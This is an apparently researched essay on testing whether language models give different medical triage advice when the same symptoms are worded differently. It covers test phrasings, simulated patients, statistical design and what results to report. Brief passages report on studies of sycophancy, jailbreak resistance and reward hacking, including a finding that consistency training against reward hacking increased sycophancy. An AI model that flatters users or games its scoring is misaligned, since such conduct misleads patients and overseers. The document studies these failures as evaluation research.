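A system could also paraphrase a message several times and take the most common answer. This reduces the effect of small differences in wording, but not of anything all the paraphrases share, such as an apologetic tone. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) measured how often models that handle both images and text gave in to different kinds of pressure from users. The standard deviation of the results across kinds of pressure was 2.1 times that across rewordings of the same kind. Averaging ten rewordings would cut the spread due to wording to about a third (1/√10), but would not change the effect of the pressure itself.

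Paraphrasing in several different tones would avoid this, but wrong answers could outvote correct ones. Suppose a model recommends the emergency department for the clinical and plain versions of the chest-tightness message, but a doctor within 24–48 hours for the understated, anxious and apologetic ones. A majority vote would choose the doctor, although the emergency department is correct. Each paraphrase can also lose or alter a fact. No study seems to have directly tested combining answers this way in triage.

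Consistency training teaches a model to respond the same way whether or not a prompt contains added text such as a leading remark. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) compares two versions. The first trains the model to give the answer it gave to a plain prompt when a leading remark is added. The second trains the model so that its activations on the two prompts match. Both reduced sycophancy equally well, but the first made models better at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) extends the method to other parts of the model and to other problems, including users who express frustration over several turns.

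Anyone using these methods has to decide which differences a model should ignore. *Position* (2026) argues for more training of this kind and treats sycophancy as a failure of invariance, meaning that the answer changes when something irrelevant does. An apology is irrelevant, but "it has eased off" is relevant, and "a bit tight" sometimes is too. A model trained to treat all such phrases alike would lose information that a good listener uses.

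Training a model to be consistent can also make a fault worse. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) found that methods that reliably suppressed reward hacking (gaming the way a task is scored) consistently increased sycophancy. This is probably because the sycophantic answers were already consistent, so selecting for consistency would tend to keep them. A small and a large model differed about ten times as much in their answers on reward hacking as on sycophancy.

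The different outcomes may depend on which answer the model is trained to copy. In the invented case, a model trained to repeat the answer it gives to the plain report would recommend the emergency department for all five versions. If it were trained to repeat its most common answer, it would recommend seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours for all five. Both methods would reduce the flip rate to zero, but the second would make the model under-triage the two versions it used to get right.

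## Where should test phrasings come from?

In most of these experiments, researchers wrote the apologetic, anxious or understated messages themselves or had a model write them. A model could pass every such test and still give bad advice to people who write in ways the researchers didn't think of. Better tests would start from real messages. The evidence so far suggests that these are short, show little emotion and leave out facts.

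### What people write to chatbots

Paruchuri, Aziz and colleagues (2025), in *What's Up, Doc?*, selected about 11,000 English health conversations from two public collections of chatbot logs. The average message was roughly 18 words (24 tokens), and 55% of the conversations had only one user message. By their count, only about 2% of the conversations included any distress or disagreement. A test like Xia's, in which one message in six is highly anxious, therefore probably contains more fear than ordinary use. But many of the logged messages are general questions, such as what a vasectomy is, and people with a tight chest may well sound more frightened.

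Leading questions were much more common. About 23% of the messages asking about treatment named a treatment and asked whether it would work, instead of asking what would work best. Two clinicians reviewed 75 of these questions and agreed that 18 were about an inappropriate treatment. Tests that vary only how polite or anxious a message sounds leave out leading questions, which give a model an opinion to agree with.

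People also seem to write less for a chatbot than for a doctor. In an experiment published in *Nature Health*, Moritz Reis and colleagues asked 500 people to write reports of an unusual headache or flu-like symptoms, telling them that either a chatbot or a doctor would read what they wrote. The reports averaged 228.7 characters for a chatbot and 255.6 for a doctor, according to the University of Würzburg's *Medical Information Provided to AI Is Often Incomplete* (2026). Reports for a chatbot were also less suitable for judging urgency, even when the writers had the symptoms at the time. The researchers suggest that people doubt whether a machine can consider their individual circumstances, or worry about privacy.

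The difference is about as long as the sentence "It started on the stairs." Leaving that sentence out would hardly change the right advice for the invented 54-year-old. Leaving out "and I'm sweating" would shorten the message less but could matter more, so length is a poor guide to what a message has lost. These results also don't show whether people play symptoms down less with a chatbot than with a doctor, because they cover only how much people wrote.

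People may also describe their symptoms to a chatbot in a different order than they would to a doctor. In interviews for *Metacognitive Demands and Strategies While Using Off-The-Shelf AI Conversational Agents* (2026), six of 15 people worried that if they began with their most serious symptoms, they would forget to mention something else. One person described all the symptoms first, then said when they began and how severe they were. This order is more like a list than the stories patients tell doctors, which often begin with an ordinary explanation.

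### What gets lost between the person and the model

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) measured how much worse models do when ordinary people describe the case. The researchers gave each of 1,298 UK adults one or two of ten written scenarios. Participants had to say what might be wrong and choose one of five levels of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever they normally would at home, usually a search engine or a trusted website. The researchers also ran a version in which GPT-4o played the participants.

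| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models given the whole scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |
| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |

The control group named a relevant condition more often than the people using models, and did about as well at choosing the level of care.

Some of the loss occurred before the models gave their advice. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of their conversations with people, which suggests that people hadn't told them everything. More loss occurred afterwards, when people left the right condition out of their own answers. A test of phrasings can detect only the loss that occurs before the advice.

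Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16, the first message gave only part of the necessary information, and in seven of those the user mentioned more symptoms later. Amelung, Bean and colleagues (2026), in *How sensitive do we want AI to be?*, examined 12 of the trial's longer conversations. One begins "I have a pain in my tummy". The user adds that the pain is bad and lasts up to an hour only after the model asks about food and stress. The models seldom asked such questions. Users sometimes sent single words or changed the subject without explanation, which few researchers would think to put in a vignette.

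A missing fact can easily be mistaken for a change of wording. Two people described the same bleed around the brain to GPT-4o in very similar messages, but only one said that the headache had come on suddenly, which is a main warning sign of such a bleed. GPT-4o told that person to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Bean and colleagues present the different advice as inconsistency.

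The trial used models from 2024, and current ones may ask better questions. The participants were also role-playing, so they were not in pain or afraid.

### Comparing the sources

No single source offers natural wording, a wide range of cases and a known level of urgency.

| Source | Realism | Coverage | Privacy | Do researchers know the true urgency? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded consultations | Real patients, but speaking to a doctor | Mostly routine complaints | Patients must consent, and access is restricted | Sometimes, from later records |
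| Patient portal messages | Real and typed, but to a clinic the patient knows | Registered patients, few emergencies | Confidential medical records | Often, from later records |
| Public forum posts | Real and typed, but to strangers | People willing to wait for a reply | Public, but a quoted sentence can lead back to its writer | Rarely |
| Consented chat logs | Closest to what a chatbot receives | Users who agreed to share | Messages can identify people even without names | Rarely |
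| People describing a set case | Their own words, but not their own illness | Any case researchers can present | Low risk | Yes, because researchers set the facts |
| Model-written rewrites | Often too polished | Any case or style | Low risk if the case is invented | Yes, if the rewrite keeps the facts |

The One in a Million archive is a good example of what recordings offer. For *The 'One in a Million' study* (2017), Jepson, Salisbury and colleagues recorded 327 visits to 23 family doctors in the west of England. Of the eligible patients, 79% agreed to take part, and 90% of those let other researchers use their data. Using the recordings requires approval from an ethics committee and the University of Bristol. For most patients, the archive also includes related medical record entries from the three months after the visit, so researchers can sometimes find out whether a mild-sounding complaint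 became serious. But only 39 of the 518 problems discussed were cardiovascular, and the project excluded children and people who didn't speak English fluently.

Phrases from recordings also depend on the doctor's questions. Lian, Nettleton and colleagues (2021) counted 1,984 direct questions about current symptoms in 212 of these visits, and 78% of them were closed (*Modes of Interaction in Naturally Occurring Medical Encounters With General Practitioners*). One patient answered a question with "Only a bit more pain", which would be a strange opening message to a chatbot. Researchers who want first messages should take them from the patient's initial description of the problem, before the doctor starts asking questions.

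Doctors' notes are easier to obtain, but they leave out much of the patient's wording. Hardy, Usher-Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Agreement between patient's description of abdominal symptoms of possible upper gastrointestinal cancer*, compared 28 of the archive's recordings with the notes and found 67 mismatches and 43 matches. Doctors almost always recorded "pain" but usually omitted or altered "discomfort". One patient said that medicine had settled an upper abdominal pain "a little bit", then added, "But it's still there". The notes mentioned neither the medicine nor its effect. The doctor may have understood the patient and written little down, but a model that turned those notes into a patient's message would have to invent the patient's way of speaking.

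Patient portals, where people type messages to their own clinic, could supply real wording along with the sender's medical record. But clinics usually tell people not to use portals in an emergency, so messages about a tight chest would be rare and might come mostly from people who didn't think the symptom was urgent.

Chat logs have a different weakness, which is that they may not reveal the writer's real situation. Paruchuri and colleagues give the example of a message that mentions dizziness and a runny nose, then continues, "I can't breathe, I'm bored, I'm not hungry, what's wrong?" The writer may have been struggling for air, which is an emergency, or may have had a blocked nose, probably from a cold, and the log doesn't show which. People may also hold back when they know their messages will become public, and some pose as clinicians to get fuller answers.

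Later messages in a log also depend on the chatbot's replies. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) describes an earlier study in which people talked either to a language model or to dermatologists posing as a chatbot. People sent more messages and answered more questions when talking to the dermatologists. Logs from an old chatbot that rarely asked anything may therefore be a poor guide to how people would answer a better one.

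Asking people to write messages avoids many of these problems, but it matters who writes them. ICT&health's *AI chatbots still fall short as digital doctors* reports on a "Diagnose-a-thon" in which 34 staff and students at Penn State wrote 212 health prompts. They wrote about both real and hypothetical concerns, and could write as patients or as physicians. University staff and students probably describe symptoms more precisely than many other people.

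### How realistic are simulated patients?

Researchers use simulated patients partly because privacy rules often prevent access to real conversations. For the same reason, *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* (2026) compares model-generated patients with actors trained to play patients, rather than with real patients. A simulation that closely matches the actors could also share traits that real patients may lack, such as knowing in advance which facts matter.

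In the UK trial, simulated patients predicted real people's results poorly. When the simulated patients scored ten points higher on choosing the right level of care, real people scored only two to three points higher. For naming conditions, there was no relationship between the two groups' scores. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, the simulated patients chose the right level of care either every time or never. Real people's results were more mixed, and this difference may partly explain the weak relationship.

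Simulated users may be too easy to help. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared them with real people on customer service tasks. When GPT-4o played the user, only 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29% of people's. AI agents completed 63.6% of tasks with real people and up to 77.8% with simulated users, which tended to give all the relevant information at the start. In *Is This Really a Human Peer Supporter?* (2025), experts likewise found a simulated client in distress too agreeable and too grammatical. Neither study involved triage, but a simulated patient who volunteers every fact in tidy sentences would also hide the problems a model has with real patients.

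### A scripted minimizer

*DischargeBench* (Jang, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models explain aftercare to people leaving hospital. A fifth of its 320 simulated patients are "minimizers", who play down their symptoms. A script written specifically for minimizers instructs the model playing them to consistently present serious symptoms as minor or temporary, underreport how bad and how frequent they are, deflect concern with cheerful remarks such as "I'm fine, really", and show no distress.

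Recorded patients are much less consistent. They often start with the mild part and then report the worrying part, or add a detail when the doctor stays silent. The patient whose pain had settled "a little bit" immediately added that it was still there. The script includes no such follow-up, and the benchmark's design may even discourage one, because another model checks each of the simulated patient's messages against the script and can correct a patient who drifts out of role. It might treat a minimizer's admission of fear as a mistake.

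The script also changes facts. It uses "a little soreness" as the version of "sharp pain" for a patient who minimizes symptoms, but sharp and sore are different kinds of pain, and the difference can matter for diagnosis. Reporting frequent pain as occasional changes the facts too. If a model gave such a patient less urgent advice, nobody could tell whether the mild wording or the false information caused it.

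The script gives no reason for playing symptoms down. People in *How and Why Patient Concerns Influence Pain Reporting* said they had underreported pain because they were embarrassed, didn't want to sound dramatic or thought they could handle it. Such reasons can make people describe the same symptom differently to different listeners. In *Whose voice counts?*, a study of family caregivers in South Korea, a woman says her mother, who has heart disease, complains to her of a tight chest but tells the doctor she is fine. The mother worries that the doctor might suggest more tests. She might be franker with a chatbot, which can't order tests, or she might treat it like a doctor, and a fixed personality can't represent how her account depends on the listener.

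Two emergency physicians talked to 48 of the simulated patients and approved at least 91% of the portrayals on each of five criteria, including personality. This is good evidence that the model followed its script, but much weaker evidence that real patients behave that way. Jang and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't compared the benchmark with real conversations about aftercare.

### Collecting and checking the phrasings

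Researchers should first decide whose messages the test has to represent. A chatbot for the British public and a WhatsApp service for Kenyan women with diabetes need different cases and phrasings. The description of the users should cover their languages, their likely illnesses, and whether they write for themselves or for a relative.

Researchers should then collect messages from at least two sources. Logs shared with consent by the chosen users would show how they write. People from the same population could also describe, in their own words, set cases whose true urgency is already known. How researchers present these cases matters, because participants may copy the wording. One scenario in the UK trial already contained the phrase "a really severe headache".

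For the 54-year-old's case, researchers could show participants a short film instead. Someone stops on the stairs, sits down sweating and presses a hand to the chest. A clock shows 40 minutes passing, and a caption gives the chest tightness as 7 out of 10. Participants would type what they would send to a chatbot if this were happening to them. If a participant wrote "a bit tight", researchers would know it was an understatement. Healthy participants may understate symptoms less than people who are ill and frightened, so researchers should compare the participants' messages with the logs.

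Suppose one participant writes, "prob just overdid it on the stairs but chests been a bit tight for a while now, sweating too. husband says ask someone". Two people would independently label the message's features. It starts with an ordinary explanation and hedges it ("prob"). It has one softening phrase ("a bit") and says "a while" instead of 40 minutes. It also reports the husband's advice to get help. With these labels, researchers can see which features are common and change one at a time. To test "a bit", they would delete those words and leave the spelling, the order and the husband's advice unchanged. This keeps more of a real message than asking a model to make a vignette sound casual.

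Checking is easier with a written record of the facts, such as Xia's fact anchors. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) also records why each case's urgency shouldn't be lower or higher, so a checker can see which facts a message has to keep.

Clinicians who haven't seen the model's answers should then check facts and urgency separately. Fraile Navarro and colleagues used a form of this check to catch the eight faulty rewrites among their 60. A physician judged whether each rewrite kept the facts and the same signal of urgency, and rated how plausible it sounded as a patient's message. Using two groups of clinicians would make the check stronger. One group would compare the facts in the two messages side by side. Each clinician in the other group would see only one version and rate its urgency, since anyone who saw both might guess that they were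 supposed to match.

Researchers should also record how urgent the message makes the case seem separately from how urgent the case is. If a participant leaves out the sweating and the 40 minutes, a model shouldn't lose marks for asking questions before it decides.

The two checks sort the pairs into four groups.

| | Clinicians give both messages the same urgency | Clinicians give them different urgency |
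|---|---|---|
| Same facts | Clean pair, which tests wording | Doubtful pair, in which the wording may be evidence or may have swayed the clinicians |
| Different facts | Tests whether a model ignores facts that shouldn't change the advice | Tests whether a model responds to facts that should |

The two headache messages from the UK trial would probably belong at the bottom right, because sudden onset is a fact that should change the advice.

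Researchers should keep the doubtful pairs as a separate class. For *ALLMTS*, a second nurse editor reviewed every scenario, and the team revised or discarded those on which the two editors disagreed. That makes sense for testing whether a system follows triage guidelines, but in a test of wording it would remove many of the cases in which "a bit" could reasonably matter. The separate class should also include any pairs for which the checkers can't agree whether a fact has changed, such as "it won't stop" and "it's been 40 minutes". A changed answer in this class isn't automatically an error, so researchers could check whether the model's advice changes more than the clinicians' does, and whether its reply includes the question that would settle the doubt, such as how bad the tightness is.

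## How many phrasings does a test need, and what should it report?

Suppose researchers have 60 checked cases, ten phrasings of each, and money for 600 calls to a model. They could send every phrasing once, or send one phrasing of each case ten times. They could also write 540 more cases and send one phrasing of each of the 600. These three designs measure different things. Until a few years ago, researchers rarely faced this choice because tests usually had only one wording.

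### From one prompt to many

The early work varied the instructions and layout around a question without changing the question itself. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, changed only formatting, such as capitals, colons and line breaks, on 53 tasks. With ten formats per task, the median "spread", or gap in accuracy between the best and worst formats, was 7.5 points, and the largest gap they found was 76 points. Ten formats give only a lower bound on the spread, since an eleventh might score higher or lower than all of them. Formats that worked well for one model often didn't for another, so the choice of format could determine which model scored higher.

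Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, did the same for the wording of instructions, with about 5,000 rewordings, 20 models and 39 tasks. On a rhyming task, one small model scored 74% with its best instruction but 17% on average. They argued that the score to report depends on how it will be used. A company that writes its instructions once should look at the best score, because it can pick the best wording, while the average shows how well a model performs across wordings in general. The best score is of little use for triage, where nobody picks the best wording for each patient.

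Testing every question in every wording takes many model calls. *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reduces the number by using a statistical model from educational testing. It gives each wording a quality *θ* and each question a difficulty *β*, and takes the chance of a right answer to be 1/(1 + exp(*β* − *θ*)). Each answer helps estimate both numbers, so researchers can estimate the results they didn't collect. On a large set of exam questions, the method estimated how scores were distributed over 100 wordings with about as many calls as it takes to test two. The low end of that distribution takes more calls to estimate than the middle.

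This shortcut works less well for studying tone, because it assigns each wording a single quality value for all questions. An apology that made a model more cautious about one case and less cautious about another would seem to have little effect.

### Rewording the question itself

More recent studies also reword the questions. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, reworded four sets of factual and mathematical questions and tested 13 models. Average accuracy usually changed by less than five points, but on up to 23% of questions, a model's most common result across the phrasings differed from its result on the original wording. They recommend reporting three kinds of accuracy: the average over phrasings, the share of questions a model gets right in at least one phrasing, and the share it gets right in all of them.

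The 23% includes changes that don't affect accuracy, because an answer to a factual question could be correct, incorrect or "not attempted". One small model's result changed on 22% of the questions in one set, although it got only about 1% of them right in the first place. Nearly all of those changes must have been between a wrong answer and no answer.

The share of questions a model answers correctly in every phrasing also depends on how many phrasings there are. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* found that answers grew steadily less consistent as the number of paraphrases rose to five. If a model had an independent 2% chance of error on each phrasing, it would get all five phrasings right 90% of the time, but all ten only 82% of the time. This figure is comparable between two studies only if they used the same number of phrasings and runs.

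*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) divides the variance in whether a model answers correctly into a part due to question difficulty and a part due to wording. Wording accounted for roughly half of the variance in most of the open models. It can account for that much even when it changes few results. For example, if a model is right 90% of the time, the total variance is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. If half of that is due to wording, two randomly chosen wordings of a question give different results only 9% of the time. Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt once, so their figure for wording includes run-to-run noise, and they call it an upper bound.

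In the same study, Claude Opus 4.5 lost 6.5 points under the most harmful word-level change, such as adding typos, but only 0.4 under the most harmful paraphrase. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases and may have made some questions easier to read. Researchers who collect real messages should therefore keep the spelling mistakes.

Some newer methods make fewer model calls by concentrating on unstable items. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) used a small classifier to predict which items would get the same verdict under every wording. This cut the average number of calls per item from five to about two. In a triage test, though, if the classifier wrongly labeled a case stable, the test could miss a dangerous change in the verdict.

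### Cases, phrasings and runs

Generalizability theory, a branch of statistics developed for educational and psychological tests, separates the sources of variation in a score so that researchers can decide where to spend their effort. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, applies it to tests of language models. In a simple version, a test has *C* cases, *P* phrasings of each case and *R* runs of each phrasing. The variance of the average score is then:

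case variance/*C* + phrasing variance/(*CP*) + run variance/(*CPR*)

The standard error is the square root of this sum. Suppose a right answer scores 1 and a wrong answer scores 0, and the three variances are 0.10, 0.06 and 0.04. These figures would fit a model that is right about 72% of the time. The table shows four ways to use 600 calls.

| Cases | Phrasings per case | Runs per phrasing | Standard error (points) | What the test can measure besides accuracy |
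|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1 | 10 | 5.2 | Noise |
| 60 | 10 | 1 | 4.3 | Flips, but mixed with noise |
| 150 | 2 | 2 | 3.1 | Flips and noise separately |
| 600 | 1 | 1 | 1.8 | Neither |

Adding cases improves the precision of the average most, because *C* divides all three terms. But a test can detect flips only if it includes several phrasings per case. With these variances, two runs of the same message disagree about 8% of the time on whether the answer is right, which is twice the run variance. Two different phrasings of the same case disagree 20% of the time, which is twice the sum of the phrasing and run variances. The 600-case test would estimate accuracy best but couldn't measure either rate of disagreement. The design with 150 cases is a reasonable compromise.

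Messing similarly found that the best plan for exam questions was to use every available question before adding wordings. Repeating each call three times instead gave 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error. In medicine, cases run out sooner because several physicians may have to agree on the right answer to each one. Extra phrasings also need checking, but they can reuse the case's answer.

### Effects that more cases don't remove

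The formula assumes that the effects of wording in different cases are unrelated, so they tend to cancel. A register may instead shift every case in the same direction. If apologetic wording lowers a model's accuracy by three points across cases, sending 6,000 apologetic messages instead of 600 only measures the lower accuracy more precisely. Researchers have to estimate this effect separately by comparing registers on the same cases.

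Ignoring a shared effect makes a result look too certain. If researchers pick one style at random for the whole test, and styles typically shift accuracy by three points (a variance of 0.0009), the standard error for 600 cases is 3.5 points instead of 1.8. Using 6,000 cases would reduce it only to 3.1. Messing showed this problem with data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two chatbot replies is better. A model scored the same pairs of replies, and Messing calculated 95% confidence intervals from one scoring model and one wording of its instructions. With 2,000 pairs, the intervals contained the true average across scoring models and wordings only 78% of the time. With fewer pairs, the intervals were wider and contained it more often.

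A handful of shared wordings is too few to show how much results vary with the wording. In a simulation of automated scoring, *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) estimated the variance due to four versions of the scoring instructions at 0.053, with a 95% interval from 0.016 to 0.996. Kishore recommends six to ten versions, each checked by experts. This advice applies to text that all the cases share. When a hundred people each write an apologetic message about a different case, the test already contains a hundred apologies. But if researchers paste the same "Sorry to bother you" into every case, the result may not hold for other apologies.

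One faulty wording can also outweigh all the others. Messing excluded a version of the exam instructions that didn't ask for a letter, because many replies to it were cut off before they reached an answer. Including it and scoring those replies as wrong would have raised the share of variance due to wording from 2.7% to 70%.

When models answer in prose, the choice of judge is another shared effect. In Messing's analysis of a safety benchmark, differences among three judging models accounted for 73% of the variance in the average score. A triage test with prose answers therefore needs more than one judge.

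### What to report

No single number describes how wording affects a model. A test should report at least five.

| Measure | How to calculate it | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Paired change by register | Score in one register minus score in plain wording, on the same cases | Gains and losses that cancel |
| Flip rate above noise | Disagreement between wordings minus disagreement between reruns | Small shifts in one direction |
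| Direction of error | Under-triage and over-triage, counted separately in each register | Which patients the errors affect |
| Result for the worst-served group | The measures above, for each group of patients | How large the group is |
| Weighted average | Score in each register times that register's share of real messages | Poor results in rare registers |

Pairing matters because cases differ in difficulty. Suppose researchers test 150 plain and 150 apologetic messages, twice each, with the variances used above. The standard error of the difference is 3.3 points if both registers describe the same cases and 4.9 if they describe different ones. With different cases, any difference in difficulty between the two sets would also look like an effect of tone. For example, a supplement to *Sense and Sensitivity* reports that GPT-4o's accuracy on whether patients should come in fell from 95.3%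 to 73.6% under colorful language. But the higher figure covers all the original cases, and the lower one covers only the two collections that had tone rewrites. Gourabathina and colleagues warn readers not to treat such comparisons as paired effects.

Reruns also help more in a paired comparison than in an average, because pairing removes the variation in difficulty that would otherwise outweigh the noise. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives an example with 164 programming questions. Two models had to differ by 11 points to be distinguishable without pairing, by 8 with pairing, and by 2 to 4 with pairing and averaging over reruns. The same reasoning applies to comparing two wordings given to one model. Small effects still require many cases. With the variances above and two runs, estimating a register's effect with a standard error of one point would take 1,600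 cases.

*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) calculates a flip rate from several runs by comparing every answer to one prompt with every answer to the other and finding the share of pairs that differ. Suppose four runs of the plain report give D, D, D and C, and four runs of the apologetic message give D, C, C and C. Ten of the 16 pairs differ, so the flip rate is 62.5%. But within each wording, three of the six possible pairs of runs (50%) also differ, so the flip rate above noise is only 12.5 points.

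This measure is poor at detecting a small, steady shift. If a model chooses between two options with probability *p* under one wording and *q* under the other, the expected flip rate exceeds noise by (*p* − *q*)². An apology that lowered the chance of "emergency department" from 90% to 80% in every case would add only one percentage point to the flip rate, but the paired change would be ten percentage points.

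Researchers also have to measure the noise for each system. *ALLMTS*, which follows written triage guidelines, was right in all ten runs on 47 of 50 scenarios, making it much steadier than the web-search method in the same study. *EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026) changed the gender and first name in over 9,000 emergency department cases and asked five models for an urgency level. Noise was a small part of the total variation. Gemini 3 Flash changed its level in 11.7% of pairs, compared with 0.4% when given the same prompt again.

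The same study shows why a test should report the direction of changes separately from their frequency. Nemotron 3 Super changed its answer most often, in 43.8% of pairs, but its changes favored neither gender by much. DeepSeek V3.1 gave the less urgent level to the female version about twice as often as to the male one. Ranking the models by flip rate alone would have wrongly made Nemotron the main concern for women's care.

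Flip rates can differ just as much between kinds of rewording. *PSF-Med* (2026), a test of models that answer questions about medical images, found that replacing words changed 6–8% of answers, while rewordings close to a negation changed 25–35%. The second kind may be more likely to alter the meaning by accident. An overall flip rate would depend heavily on how many of each kind the researchers included.

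An average has the same weakness unless researchers say which mix of messages it represents. *Toward Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) makes this point about test settings in general. For triage, the natural weight for each register is its share of real messages from people with the illness in question. If nobody knows the shares, researchers can report the average under several plausible mixes.

### When the worst case matters more

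Suppose a model recognizes an emergency in 95% of plain messages, 80% of understated ones and 60% of apologetic ones, and these make up 70%, 20% and 10% of emergency messages. The weighted average is 88.5%. Out of 10,000 emergency messages, the model would miss 350 plain ones, 400 understated ones and 400 apologetic ones. Apologetic messages would make up more than a third of the misses, though they are only a tenth of the total.

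The average is a poor guide here, because good advice to one person doesn't make up for missing another's heart attack, and someone who habitually apologizes gets the 60% rate every time. An average works well when errors are minor and fall on everyone in turn. The worst register should have its own minimum standard, whatever the average. Over-triage needs a limit too, because a model could otherwise meet that standard by sending everyone to hospital.

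The worst case also matters when people can try again. A frightened patient who dislikes the advice may rephrase the question until the answer is reassuring. If each of five phrasings had an independent 5% chance of producing "stay at home", the patient would have a 23% chance of getting that answer at least once.

But the lowest score in a test is partly due to chance. If a model's true accuracy is 90% in each of ten registers, and each register is tested on a different set of 50 cases, the lowest of the ten scores will typically be about 83%. Researchers can avoid this error by using half of the cases to find the worst register and the other half to measure the model's accuracy in it.
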